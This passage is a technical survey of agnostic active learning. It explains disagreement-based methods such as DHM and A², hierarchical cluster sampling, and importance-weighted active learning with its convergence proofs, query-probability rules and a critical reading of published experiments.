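The labeled set contains every input the learner has seen, so its mix of inputs is representative. The wrong labels in it shift the error rates of all surviving hypotheses equally, so their ranking does not change.

The best hypothesis in the class must agree with every inferred label, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that with high probability it does. Suppose it has agreed with all of them so far, and DHM is about to infer a − for a new point. If the best hypothesis predicted + there, it would be one of the candidates for the + fit. It would then have at least as many errors as the + hypothesis that DHM found, and therefore many more than the − hypothesis. DHM only infers a label when this difference is too large to be due to chance, so the − hypothesis would also have a lower error rate than the best hypothesis over the whole population, which is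 a contradiction.

The threshold learner in the four-group example went wrong because it used only one cut to judge how certain B's labels were. DHM uses all the cuts that might still be best, as Dasgupta points out, and after a few labels from A and D these cuts lie on both sides of B. When an input from B arrives, a hypothesis that labels it + and one that labels it − fit about equally well, so DHM queries it.

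### The disagreement coefficient

The savings depend on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving hypotheses get closer to the best one. Hanneke introduced a measure of this called the disagreement coefficient. Take all the hypotheses whose predictions differ from those of the best hypothesis on at most a share r of the population, and let DIS(r) be the set of inputs about which any of them disagree. The coefficient is

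θ = sup P(DIS(r)) / r, over all r > 0,

the largest ratio between the share of the population in dispute and the distance r. For thresholds, θ is 2, because cuts within a distance r of the best one can lie on either side of it and put a share of 2r in dispute. For linear boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, θ is at most √d.

A rough calculation shows how the label bounds depend on θ. When all of CAL's surviving hypotheses are within r of the best, it queries at most a share θr of new inputs. Halving r takes on the order of d/r inputs, where d is the VC dimension, so CAL queries about θd of them. Reducing r to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings. If the best error rate is ν, however, r stops shrinking near ν, because two hypotheses with error rate ν can differ on a share 2ν of inputs. DHM then keeps querying a share of about θν. It needs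 about dν/ε² inputs to reach the required accuracy, so it queries about θdν²/ε² of them.

Dasgupta gives the following bounds, shown here without constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Passive learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Some hypothesis is perfect | d/ε | θd · log(1/ε), with CAL |
| The best error rate is ν | d/ε + dν/ε² | θ · (d · log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²), with DHM |

Apart from θ, the last term matches the number of labels that any active learner needs on the hardest distributions. The bound for A² grows with θ² instead of θ. Even if θ is large, neither algorithm can do much worse than passive learning. A² needs at most about twice as many labels as a passive learner using the same kind of bounds, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that DHM's worst case is of the same order as the passive bound.

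Some simple problems have a large θ. Suppose each hypothesis is an interval on a line, with inputs labeled + inside and − outside, and the true interval holds 1% of the population. A tiny interval anywhere else differs from the true one on barely more than 1% of the population. Hypotheses within that distance of the true one therefore disagree about every input, and θ is at least 100. The learner has to query almost every input until it locates the interval. After that, θ is effectively 4, and the learner can query less often. In a simulation with 10% noise and an interval holding 20% of the population, DHM queried 2,141 of 10,000 inputs, at first all over the line and eventually near the interval's two ends.

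Disagreement-based methods can also be inefficient where a better active learner exists. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, therefore compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same hypothesis class and input distribution. If any algorithm can get within a constant factor of the lowest error rate with m queries, theirs does so with on the order of m · log|H| queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. They also prove that doing better in general is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to do better. Their target is weaker than that of A² and DHM, which aim to come within ε of the lowest error rate instead of within a constant multiple of it.

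### What the guarantees cost

A² and DHM have to decide when a difference in errors is too large to be chance, and the general-purpose bounds they use for this are very cautious. DHM infers a label when the two error rates, e₊ and e₋, differ by more than

Δ = β² + β · (√e₊ + √e₋),

where β is roughly √(d · log n / n) after n inputs. With the full published formula and a 5% chance of failure, DHM would see about 60,000 inputs in the four-group example before it inferred any labels in the left half of C. By then it would have queried more than 4,000 inputs from B and C, and it would have queried nearly all of the first 1,000 inputs in the stream. A passive learner that wanted the same certainty would need all 60,000 labels. But a passive learner can run without the bound, and 1,000 labels are then usually enough.

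To see how much a perfect bound would help, Dasgupta ran a simulation in which the algorithm used the smallest Δ that never eliminated the best hypothesis, a value a real learner can't know. The task was to separate two overlapping classes in ten dimensions, where the best linear boundary has an error rate of 5%. The algorithm queried fewer than 70 of 500 inputs, and after 50 queries it was as accurate as a passive learner with about 500 labels. But it had no advantage over the passive learner until its error rate fell to about 8%. Methods that query every input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree save few labels early on, when the hypotheses disagree on almost every input. More aggressive methods could save labels sooner, but it is harder to prove that they avoid sampling bias.

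DHM also has to find a hypothesis with the fewest possible errors on the queried labels, which is easy for thresholds and intervals but NP-hard for linear boundaries in many dimensions. DHM can run with a convex substitute such as the logistic loss, but its proofs cover only the zero-one loss. Hypotheses that predict the same label for an input have the same zero-one error on it, so inferred labels change every surviving hypothesis's error count by the same amount. This argument fails for the logistic loss, which can differ between two such hypotheses because one may be more confident than the other.

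### Random queries inside clusters

A learner can also avoid lasting harm from the bias by clustering the unlabelled pool before it requests labels. If the pool falls into five clusters and each contains only one class, five labels are enough. Real clusters may contain several classes, and a pool may cluster well at several levels of detail. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, handle this with a tree of clusters that repeatedly splits the whole pool until each point is on its own.

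The learner starts at the top of the tree and follows three rules. It may choose which cluster to query, but it must draw the point within that cluster at random. It may replace a cluster only with the smaller clusters below it in the tree. The labels may influence when it splits a cluster but not how, because the tree is fixed beforehand. As a result, a random draw from a large cluster is also a random draw from whichever smaller cluster the point falls in, so the learner can reuse every label after a split. It always has a random sample from each cluster and can use it to calculate how mixed the cluster's labels might be. When the labeling budget runs out, the learner gives every point the majority label of its cluster.

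In the four-group example, the first split might separate A and B from C and D, giving a left-hand cluster that is 90% − and a right-hand one that is 95% +. Suppose the first ten labels from the left-hand cluster are all −. Uncertainty sampling would then query elsewhere. The cluster-based learner can calculate, at 95% confidence, that up to about 26% of the cluster could still be +, so it doesn't treat the cluster as settled. Each further query there has a one in ten chance of landing in B. Once some + labels turn up, the learner can split the cluster into A and B, and it then needs few further labels from either. It can also divide C in two and so label the whole pool correctly, which no threshold can do. A threshold fitted to the fully labelled pool would then be the best threshold, because the pool has the same mix of inputs as the population.

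The guarantee depends on how well the tree's clusters match the labels. Suppose some set of k clusters in the tree covers the pool, and at most a fraction ε of the points in each cluster differ from its majority label. The learner will then label the pool with an error rate on the order of ε, using on the order of k · m/ε labels, where m is the depth of the deepest of those clusters. If the clusters are unrelated to the labels, k may be close to the number of points, and the method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Its error estimates remain valid even then, so they can still show that the clusters aren't helping.

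Dasgupta tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a standard clustering algorithm that used no information specific to digits. The tree contained a set of 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for only 12% of the images, and the learner needed about 400 queries on average to find a set at least that good. At first, a classifier trained on the resulting labels did better than one trained on the labels of randomly chosen images. Later queries went mostly to clusters of easily confused digits, such as 3s, 5s and 8s. Dasgupta notes that nobody has a clear account of when the method beats random sampling, or by how much.

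## Importance-weighted active learning and why it converges

Disagreement-based and cluster-based methods avoid lasting harm from sampling bias by restricting which points the learner may query. Importance weighting lets the learner favour any inputs, as long as it queries at random with known probabilities.

### Weighting before adaptive queries

Researchers weighted actively chosen data before anyone had a proof that covered queries guided by earlier labels. In *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*, Sugiyama (2006) fitted curves by weighted least squares. This method multiplies each labelled point's squared error by its importance weight, here a ratio of probability densities, and minimises the total.

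In one test, the model was a quadratic and the true curve was a quadratic plus a small cubic term, whose size varied. The learner chose how widely to spread 100 inputs. With the largest cubic term, the average squared error was 0.0046 with weights, 0.0060 with inputs drawn at random from the population, and 0.124 for an unweighted learner that chose its spread as if the quadratic were correct. With no cubic term, the unweighted learner did best, at 0.0013 against 0.0021 with weights, because the weights added variance and there was no bias to remove. On eight benchmark datasets, the weighted method always had a lower average error than random sampling. The unweighted method had a lower error than the weighted one on three of the datasets, but on another its error was about 70% higher than with random sampling.

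Before it receives any labels, Sugiyama's learner fixes the density from which it will draw all its inputs. It therefore can't use its first labels to find a boundary and then query near it. The density can be fixed in advance because the criterion the learner minimises depends only on the inputs, but the theory justifies that criterion only for approximately correct models. The learner also needs the population's density or an estimate of it.

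Bach (2007), in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, let each query depend on the model fitted so far, which could be a logistic regression or another generalized linear model. Bach showed that when the sampling densities don't depend on earlier data, weighting by the density ratio leads to the same parameters as random sampling, even if the model is misspecified. But the proof for adaptive queries assumed a correct model, and in that case a skewed mix of inputs doesn't bias the parameters in the long run, even without weighting.

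Bach also chose the sampling density to minimise the estimated error after one more label, while limiting the variance of the weights. But the analysis was asymptotic, so it did not establish how many labels would be enough. In simulations with up to 100 labels, the method did better when it chose queries using weights of one instead of full importance weights.

### The algorithm

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved convergence for adaptive queries and misspecified models, with a bound that holds for finite samples. Their algorithm, IWAL, works on a stream. It starts with an empty set S of labelled examples and handles the t-th input like this:

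1. Receive the unlabelled input xₜ.
2. Set a query probability pₜ, using xₜ and the history: the earlier inputs, query probabilities and coin flips, and the labels bought so far.
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability pₜ. On heads, request the label yₜ and add (xₜ, yₜ, 1/pₜ) to S. On tails, add nothing.
4. Choose the hypothesis in H with the smallest total loss on S, counting each example's loss 1/pₜ times.

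Line 2 does not specify how to set pₜ. The researchers' own rule, loss-weighting, makes pₜ larger where the hypotheses still under consideration differ more in their possible losses. The loss in line 4 can be any loss with values between 0 and 1, whereas the proofs for A² and DHM cover only the zero-one loss. In practice, any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can carry out line 4.

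The weight can simply be 1/pₜ because inputs in the stream already follow the population distribution. Only the coin flip that decides whether to query a label changes their proportions, and its probability, pₜ, is known. Unlike Sugiyama's learner, this one therefore doesn't need the population's density.

### Why the weighted loss is unbiased

Let Qₜ be 1 if the learner queries xₜ and 0 if it doesn't. After T inputs, the weighted loss of a hypothesis h is

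R̂_T(h) = (1/T) · Σₜ (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ).

The sum runs over all T inputs, and unlabelled inputs contribute zero. Line 4 minimises this quantity, since dividing by T doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest value.

As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, each input contributes on average what it would have contributed if the learner had bought every label:

pₜ · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ)/pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · 0 = ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ).

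Since xₜ and yₜ come from the population, averaging over them gives the population risk R(h). The same holds for every t and every history, so R̂_T(h) is an unbiased estimate of R(h).

The calculation assumes that the coin lands heads with probability pₜ regardless of yₜ. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) state this as the condition that Qₜ must be independent of yₜ, given the inputs so far and the earlier labels and coin flips. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) relies on the same condition in a related problem, where a learner acquires advice on only some of its training examples. Its decision to acquire advice may depend on the input and past records, but not on the current label or on how the source of advice would perform.

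### The four groups with weights

In Dasgupta's four-group example, uncertainty sampling got stuck with a cut in C that misclassifies all of B, while the best cut misclassifies only the left half of C. Suppose a learner queries every input from C, where it is uncertain, and any other input with probability 0.1. It requests about 1,450 labels from a stream of 10,000 inputs.

| Group | Inputs in the stream | Query probability | Labels bought | Weight of each label |
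|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| D | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 |

Without weights, the cut in C makes 50 errors on these labels and the best cut makes 250, so the learner still picks the wrong cut even though it has labels from B this time. A longer stream wouldn't help, because both counts would grow in proportion. The learner would have to query more than half of the inputs outside C before the errors in B outnumbered those in the left half of C.

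With weights, the 50 errors in B count as 500, or 5% of the 10,000 inputs. The 250 errors in C still count as 250, or 2.5%. Both figures match the true error rates, and the learner picks the best cut.

These figures are averages, and the number of labels from B varies by chance. Over many such streams, the estimated gap between the two cuts would average 2.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the wrong cut would rarely look better. But a passive learner with 1,450 random labels would estimate the gap about equally well. The weights remove the bias here, but these query probabilities don't reduce the number of labels needed to compare the cuts.

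The weights fail if the label affects whether the learner receives it. Suppose the annotators skip 60% of the + examples sent to them, but the learner still records a query probability of 0.1. B then yields 20 labels instead of 50, and the estimated error rate of the cut in C falls to 2%. That is below the best cut's 2.5%, so the learner picks the wrong cut again.

### From unbiased to consistent

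An unbiased estimate can still be far off in almost every run. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford prove in their Theorem 1 that IWAL's estimates become accurate for all hypotheses at once if the query probabilities have a floor. Suppose that H is finite and that every pₜ is at least some constant p_min > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|R̂_T(h) − R(h)| ≤ α, where α = (√2/p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T).

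Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the smallest weighted loss and h* the one with the smallest risk. The risk of ĥ is at most its weighted loss plus α. That weighted loss is no larger than the weighted loss of h*, which is at most the risk of h* plus α. So R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2α, and since α shrinks to zero as the stream gets longer, the method is consistent.

The theorem is hard to prove because the terms of the weighted loss aren't independent. A surprising label from B may lead the learner to query B more often, which changes the weights of later labels. The usual bounds for random samples therefore don't apply, so the proof uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair coin-tossing game are an example. The gambler may change the stake after every toss, and the game stays fair as long as the stake doesn't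 depend on the next toss.

For a fixed hypothesis h, let

Uₜ = (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) − R(h).

Given the history, Uₜ has an expected value of zero, whatever pₜ the history led the learner to choose. The calculation is the same one that showed the weighted loss to be unbiased. The running total U₁ + … + Uₜ is therefore a martingale, with 1/pₜ as the stake in a fair game. If pₜ depended on yₜ, the expected value would generally not be zero, and the total would not be a martingale.

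The floor limits the stakes, since no Uₜ can be larger than 1/p_min in size. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales with bounded steps, then limits how far the total can drift. After dividing by T, it gives

P(|R̂_T(h) − R(h)| > λ/(p_min · √T)) < 2e^(−λ²/2).

Setting λ = √(2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))) makes the right-hand side δ/|H|. Summing these failure probabilities over all hypotheses in H gives at most δ, which completes the proof.

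The theorem guarantees convergence, but its bound is too loose for planning a labelling budget. With 100 candidate cuts in the four-group example, a floor of 0.1 and 95% confidence, α is 0.41 after 10,000 inputs. To rule out the cut in C, α must fall below 0.0125, which takes about 10.6 million inputs. The same kind of bound for passive learning requires about 27,000 labels.

The bound is loose partly because Azuma's inequality accounts for how large each step can be but not how rarely large steps occur. A loss with weight 1/p enters the sum only with probability p, so its variance is at most (1/p)² · p = 1/p. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues use this limit on the variance to prove a bound in which the required number of inputs grows roughly as 1/p_min instead of 1/p_min². In the example, their bound requires about 4.5 million inputs.

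The theorem covers only finite classes, though according to the 2009 paper the argument extends to infinite ones with finite VC dimension. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) give a bound that uses no measure of the class's complexity. In their proof, every input in the stream has a hypothetical twin, and a fair coin decides which of the two the learner receives. The less information the final model's losses contain about these coin flips, the smaller the bound on the expected gap between its weighted training loss and its true risk. The result gives no high-probability guarantee, and the bound still contains the factor 1/p_min.

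### How low the query probability can go

The weighted loss is unbiased as long as every pₜ is positive, even if the probabilities have no shared positive lower bound. Langford states the consistency result for all methods that choose p > 0, which is too broad if taken literally.

Suppose the learner in the four-group example queries every input in C, and queries the t-th input with probability 1/t² if it comes from another group. Every query probability is positive, but outside C the probabilities shrink so fast that the learner has about a 92% chance of never querying a label from B, however long the stream runs. In that case it settles on the cut in C. The estimate is right on average only because, in rare runs, the learner queries a label from B late and gives it an enormous weight, such as a million for the thousandth input.

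Replacing 1/t² with 1/t does not make the learner converge. The learner then keeps getting labels from B, but a label that arrives at time t has weight t. Dividing that weight by the t inputs seen so far gives 1, so the single label raises the estimated error rate of the cut in C by 100 percentage points. The estimate gradually falls until the next label from B arrives, and the learner keeps switching between the two cuts.

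Any floor that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/√t, does work. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) studies data from contextual bandits, algorithms that choose an action in each situation and see only the outcome of that action. Active learning fits this description if the two actions are to query and to pass, and only the outcome of a query counts. The paper proves that when the floor is t^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the excess risk of the weighted learner shrinks like T^(−(1−β)/2) for hypothesis classes that aren't too complex.

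Halving the excess risk takes about four times as many inputs with a constant floor and about 16 times as many with a floor of 1/√t. But with the shrinking floor, the learner queries less often over time. If it always queries at the floor, 16 times as many inputs require only about four times as many labels. A shrinking floor can therefore suit a learner with plenty of unlabelled data.

### What the learner converges to

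IWAL converges to the best hypothesis in its class for any population, whichever examples come first. In the four-group example, the best threshold still has an error rate of 2.5%, and weights can't improve on it.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues point out that the weighted labels also give unbiased risk estimates for any hypothesis, including those outside the class for which the learner collected them. Someone could later use the same 1,450 labels to fit a rule with several cuts that classifies all four groups correctly. A method that tracks a version space chooses labels to separate the hypotheses of one class, so its labels may not be reusable in this way. Such methods are also more brittle, because a single mistake can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. IWAL searches the whole class again after every input, so it can recover from an early mistake.

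The guarantee is relative to the labels the annotators give. If they consistently mark B as −, the cut in C will appear to make no errors, and the learner will converge to it even though its true error rate is 5%.

The proof also assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging population. Suppose B shrinks from 5% of the population to 2% after the labelling ends, while C stays the same size. The cut in C then has an error rate of 2%, which is lower than the 2.5% of the cut that the learner chose. The weights made the labelled sample representative of the population before this change. To correct for it, the weight of each label from B would need to be multiplied by B's new share divided by its old one, and that ratio can't be worked out from the query probabilities.

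## Choosing query probabilities: variance, label savings and experiments

Importance weights make the learner converge if the query probabilities have a fixed floor, but the number of labels it needs depends on those probabilities. In the four-group example, suppose the learner still queries every input in C but lowers the probability elsewhere from 0.1 to 0.01. Over 10,000 inputs, it requests about 595 labels instead of 1,450. About five of them come from B, each with a weight of 100. If it gets exactly five labels from B, it correctly estimates the error rate of the cut in C at 5%. If it gets only two, the estimate is 2%, which is below the best cut's 2.5%, and the learner picks the wrong cut. It gets two or fewer in roughly 12% of runs. A passive learner with 595 random labels makes the same mistake only about 1% of the time.

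The cause is variance. An input on which a hypothesis has loss ℓ contributes ℓ/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the coin flip adds a variance of

ℓ² · (1/p − 1).

For a loss of 1, that variance is 0 when p = 1, 9 when p = 0.1 and 99 when p = 0.01. When the learner compares two hypotheses, the difference between their losses replaces ℓ. Inputs on which the two have equal losses add no variance to the comparison, however rarely the learner queries them. In the example, this applies to A and D, which both cuts classify correctly. Rare queries in B make the estimate unreliable. The gap between the two cuts is 2.5 percentage points, and its estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with a floor of 0.01, compared with 0.7 with a floor of 0.1. The learner should therefore concentrate its queries where the hypotheses that might still be best differ most in their losses.

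### Loss-weighting

The loss-weighting rule from the 2009 paper by Beygelzimer and colleagues puts this idea into practice. The learner keeps a set Hₜ of surviving hypotheses, which at first is all of H. After each input, it removes every hypothesis whose weighted loss exceeds the smallest one by more than a slack Δₜ. It then sets the next query probability to

pₜ = max [ℓ(f(xₜ), y) − ℓ(g(xₜ), y)], over all f and g in Hₜ and all labels y.

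The query probability is the largest difference in loss that any label could produce between two surviving hypotheses. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, each hypothesis predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between the two. If the surviving hypotheses' predictions for an input range from 0.6 to 0.7, the query probability is 0.1. A label queried there has a weight of 10, but the losses of any two surviving hypotheses differ by at most 0.1, so the weighted difference is at most 1. If the predictions range from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability is 0.8 and the weight is 1.25, so the weighted difference is again at most 1.

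The rule therefore needs no fixed floor. The earlier convergence proof limited the size of each weighted loss, which can be as large as 1/p_min. Theorem 2 of the same paper looks only at differences between survivors. For two of them, f and g, let

Zₜ = (Qₜ/pₜ) · [ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ) − ℓ(g(xₜ), yₜ)] − [R(f) − R(g)].

Both hypotheses survived every earlier round, so every earlier pₜ was at least as large as the difference between their losses. The weighted difference then lies between −1 and 1, as does the true one, and Zₜ is never larger than 2 in size. The running total of the Zₜ is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated difference between any two survivors is always within

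Δ_T = √((8/T) · ln(2T(T+1)|H|²/δ))

of the true difference. No query probability appears in this formula. Since the best hypothesis has the lowest true risk, its weighted loss can exceed the smallest one by at most Δ_T, so the learner never removes it. All survivors after T inputs have risks within 2Δ_{T−1} of each other, so any of them is nearly as good as the best. Even a query probability of zero does no harm, because it means that all the survivors have the same loss on that input, whatever its label.

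With the zero-one loss, two surviving hypotheses' losses on an input differ by either 0 or 1. The learner therefore queries every input on which surviving hypotheses disagree and no others, and every label has a weight of 1. This makes loss-weighting a disagreement-based method like A² and DHM. In the four-group example, once only the cuts between A and D survive, the learner queries all of B and C. It then estimates the gap from about 1,000 labels per 10,000 inputs as precisely as a passive learner does with all 10,000 labels.

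The learner needs many inputs to get there if it uses the published slack. With 100 candidate cuts and a 5% chance of failure, the slack is 0.46 after 1,000 inputs and 0.16 after 10,000, at which point the learner still queries more than a third of new inputs. Theorem 2 guarantees ruling out the cut in C after about 2.2 million inputs. That is far fewer than the 10.6 million required by the bound with a floor of 0.1, but about 80 times as many as the corresponding passive bound requires.

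### How many labels the rule can save

Theorem 7 limits how many labels loss-weighting buys. Over the first T inputs, the expected number is at most

4θ · K · (ν·T + O(√(T · ln(|H|T/δ)))).

Here ν is the smallest risk in the class. The coefficient θ extends the disagreement coefficient to general losses. If every hypothesis in a group differs from the best one by at most r in average loss, then the largest difference within the group at a typical input is at most θr. K, the slope asymmetry of the loss, is the largest ratio of the change in loss under one label to the change under the other when switching between two predictions.

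The bound comes from considering the hypotheses that remain after t inputs. Their risks are within 2Δ of ν, so their average distance from the best hypothesis is at most about K · (2ν + 2Δ). By the definition of θ, the query probability, which equals the spread of losses at a new input, is therefore at most 4θK · (ν + Δ) on average. Since Δ shrinks roughly like 1/√t, summing this bound over T inputs gives one term that grows with T and another that grows with √T.

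If some hypothesis is perfect, ν is zero and the number of labels grows like √T. For the noiseless threshold, that would be on the order of a thousand labels where a passive learner needs a million and binary search needs 20. If ν is above zero, the learner keeps requesting a constant share of the labels, and K can make that share large. K is 1 for the zero-one loss. For the logistic loss with outputs between −B and B, the paper's upper bound on K is 1 + e^B, or about 8.4 when B is 2. With K at 8.4, even if θ = 1, the label bound is smaller than the number of inputs only if ν is below about 3%.

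For the hinge loss and the squared loss, K can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee, but the learner may still save labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example with squared loss in which nearly all inputs are zero. Every linear function through the origin predicts 0 for these inputs, so all the hypotheses have the same loss on them and the learner never queries them. If the other inputs make up 1% of the population, the learner needs 1% of the labels.

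The term ν·T is unavoidable in general, because getting within ε of the best error rate can require on the order of dν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this lower bound as Theorem 9, improving an earlier bound of ν²/ε². They construct a hard problem from d inputs. One input, which holds most of the population, always has the label +. The other d − 1 inputs share a fraction β = 2(ν + 2ε) of the population, and each has the label + with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, where γ = 2ε/β. The learner misses its target if it is wrong about which label is more likely for more than a quarter of these inputs. Detecting a bias of γ takes on the order of 1/γ² labels per input, so the total is on the order of d/γ², or dν²/ε².

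A passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε² labels for the same problem, because only a share β of its labels fall on the coins. For a best error rate of 10%, this suggests a roughly tenfold saving, but only up to constants. With ε at 1%, β is 24%, so avoiding the uninformative input cuts the number of labels only about fourfold.

The lower bound contains neither θ nor K, which leaves room for better algorithms. All general analyses before Hanneke's had an extra factor such as θ in the leading term, so they guaranteed savings only where that factor was small. Hanneke's algorithm removes this factor for the zero-one loss. Letting the classifier abstain is one way around the lower bound. In the coin problem, it could decline to predict the nearly fair coins instead of using labels to find which way they lean. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2021, according to Zhu, that active learning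 can then achieve exponential savings in general, if abstaining incurs slightly less loss than a random guess. Zhu adds an algorithm that achieves these savings efficiently.

### The 2009 experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues first tested loss-weighting on MNIST's handwritten digits, training linear classifiers with the logistic loss to tell 3s from 5s. They used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images of each digit, and compressed each image from 784 numbers to 25. The theoretical slack seemed too cautious, so they also tried a smaller one. With either slack, the active learner requested fewer than a third of the 2,000 training labels and did about as well on the test images as a passive learner that saw all of them.

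Keeping track of the survivors requires solving optimisation problems at every step, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version. It trains ten decision trees on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws, of the first tenth of the data. These trees stand in for the surviving hypotheses. The query probability is

p = p_min + (1 − p_min) · (largest difference in loss among the trees),

with p_min = 0.1. When the loss only counts errors, the learner queries an input for certain if any two trees disagree about it and with probability 0.1 if all ten agree. Labels then have a weight of either 1 or 10. On the same digits, this version matched passive learning with 65.6% of the labels. It also ran on five standard datasets.

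| Dataset | Error, active | Error, passive with all labels | Labels bought | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% | 2,000 |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% | 6,000 |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% | 230 |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 500 |

The paper's own table doesn't quite support its conclusion that the method reduced the number of labels in every experiment without any sacrifice in performance. On letter, the error rate rose from 13.0% to 13.8%, or about 48 more mistakes on the 6,000 test examples. The differences on spambase and yeast amount to one or two test examples, and the large improvement on pima amounts to only about seven.

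The comparison also favours active learning because the passive learner always receives all the labels. When a dataset has more labels than the classifier needs, a random 75% may do nearly as well as all of them. The researchers would have had to compare the two learners at the same number of labels to show that choosing the labels helped.

### Dropping the version space

Loss-weighting has to work with a shrinking set of survivors, which is hard to represent for decision trees or neural networks. Even for linear classifiers, every round adds a constraint, and the 2009 implementation enforced only the latest one. In 2010, Beygelzimer and colleagues replaced the set with two calls to an ordinary learning algorithm. For the k-th input, the learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error so far, and then the one with the lowest weighted error among those that give this input the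 opposite label. Let G be the gap between their error rates, and let

aₖ = C₀ · ln k / (k − 1),

where C₀ is a constant that controls how many labels the learner buys. If G is at most √aₖ + aₖ, the learner queries the label for certain. Otherwise, the query probability falls as G grows, roughly like aₖ · (1/G² + 1/G).

In the four-group example, suppose the learner has seen 10,000 inputs, uses the settings from the paper's experiments (C₀ = 8) and has accurate error estimates. If the next input is in B, the best alternative is the cut in C, whose error rate is only 2.5 points higher. The learner always queries when the gap is below about 9.3 points, so it queries this label. If the input is in the middle of A, any cut that labels it + also misclassifies half of A, so the gap is 22.5 points and the query probability is about 21%. At the far left of A, the probability is about 6.5%.

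For a fixed gap, these probabilities eventually fall almost as fast as 1/k. A learner that queried all of B at that rate would keep switching between the two cuts, no matter how long the stream ran. The 2010 rule avoids this because the probability falls only where the evidence already rules out the alternative. The proof shows that, with high probability, the learner has always used a query probability of at least one half on inputs where its current choice and the best hypothesis disagree, so no label that affects that comparison has a weight above 2.

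After n inputs, the learner's error bound is about the same as a passive learner's with n labels. The expected number of labels is at most about 2θν·n, plus a term that grows like √n. These guarantees cover only the zero-one loss, whereas loss-weighting also works with other losses.

In the experiments, the learner was a standard decision tree algorithm, and the alternative hypothesis was the same tree with one leaf's label changed. With equal numbers of labels, active learning had a minimal advantage over passive learning for MNIST 3s against 5s, a moderate one for all ten digits, and a substantial one on KDDCUP99, a dataset with much less noise. This agrees with the theory, in which savings shrink as the best achievable error rate rises. The result for 3s and 5s is much weaker than the earlier "fewer than a third of the labels", although the classifiers were different.

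### Optimising the query probabilities

The 2010 rule still queries nearly every input on which two good hypotheses disagree. Huang, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, introduced an algorithm called Active Cover that can query less often. It works in rounds. In each round, it looks for the lowest query probabilities P(x) that keep the variance of every comparison under control. If ĥ is the current best hypothesis, the condition for every other hypothesis h is

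E[1(h and ĥ disagree on x) / P(x)] ≤ b(h),

where the average covers inputs on which good hypotheses disagree, and the 1(·) equals 1 if h and ĥ disagree on x and 0 otherwise. The limit b(h) is looser for hypotheses that already look bad, so the learner doesn't waste labels on measuring them precisely. A separate floor prevents very large weights.

Huang and colleagues describe a problem on which Active Cover makes on the order of √n queries over n inputs, while the earlier methods make on the order of n. On most inputs, the label is a fair coin flip, and only one hypothesis, a different one each time, disagrees with the best. On the few others, the best hypothesis is always right and the rest predict at random, so only these inputs help to identify it. The 2010 rule also queries the uninformative inputs, because on each of them two hypotheses that look about equally good disagree. Active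 Cover can query them with low probability, because any single hypothesis disagrees with the best one so rarely on them that this adds little variance.

The researchers also ran the first broad comparison of efficient agnostic methods, on 22 datasets of about a thousand to a million examples each. They used an online approximation of Active Cover because the full algorithm must store every past example. Some variants of the 2010 rule made no random queries. They requested a label if G was below the threshold and otherwise used the current model's prediction as the label, so all their weights were 1. The table shows how much each method reduced test error relative to a passive learner with default settings, averaged over budgets of 10 to 10,240 labels on a logarithmic scale.

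| Method | Reduction, best settings for each dataset | Reduction, same settings for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover, online version | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| 2010 rule | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| 2010 rule, threshold depends on the error rate | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| 2010 threshold, with predicted labels | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Error-dependent threshold, with predicted labels | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

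The figures in the middle column are optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the best settings for each dataset, which someone short of labels can't do. With the same settings everywhere, a passive learner with a better learning rate reduced the error by 7.2%, and the best active method added only a little over two points. That method didn't use unequal weights. Active Cover has the strongest theory but did no better than passive learning in that comparison. With those shared settings, the two versions of the 2010 rule that kept random queries and weights began badly but outperformed the other methods after about 100 labels. The results also varied a lot with the order in which the examples arrived.

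### Bounds for a particular learning algorithm

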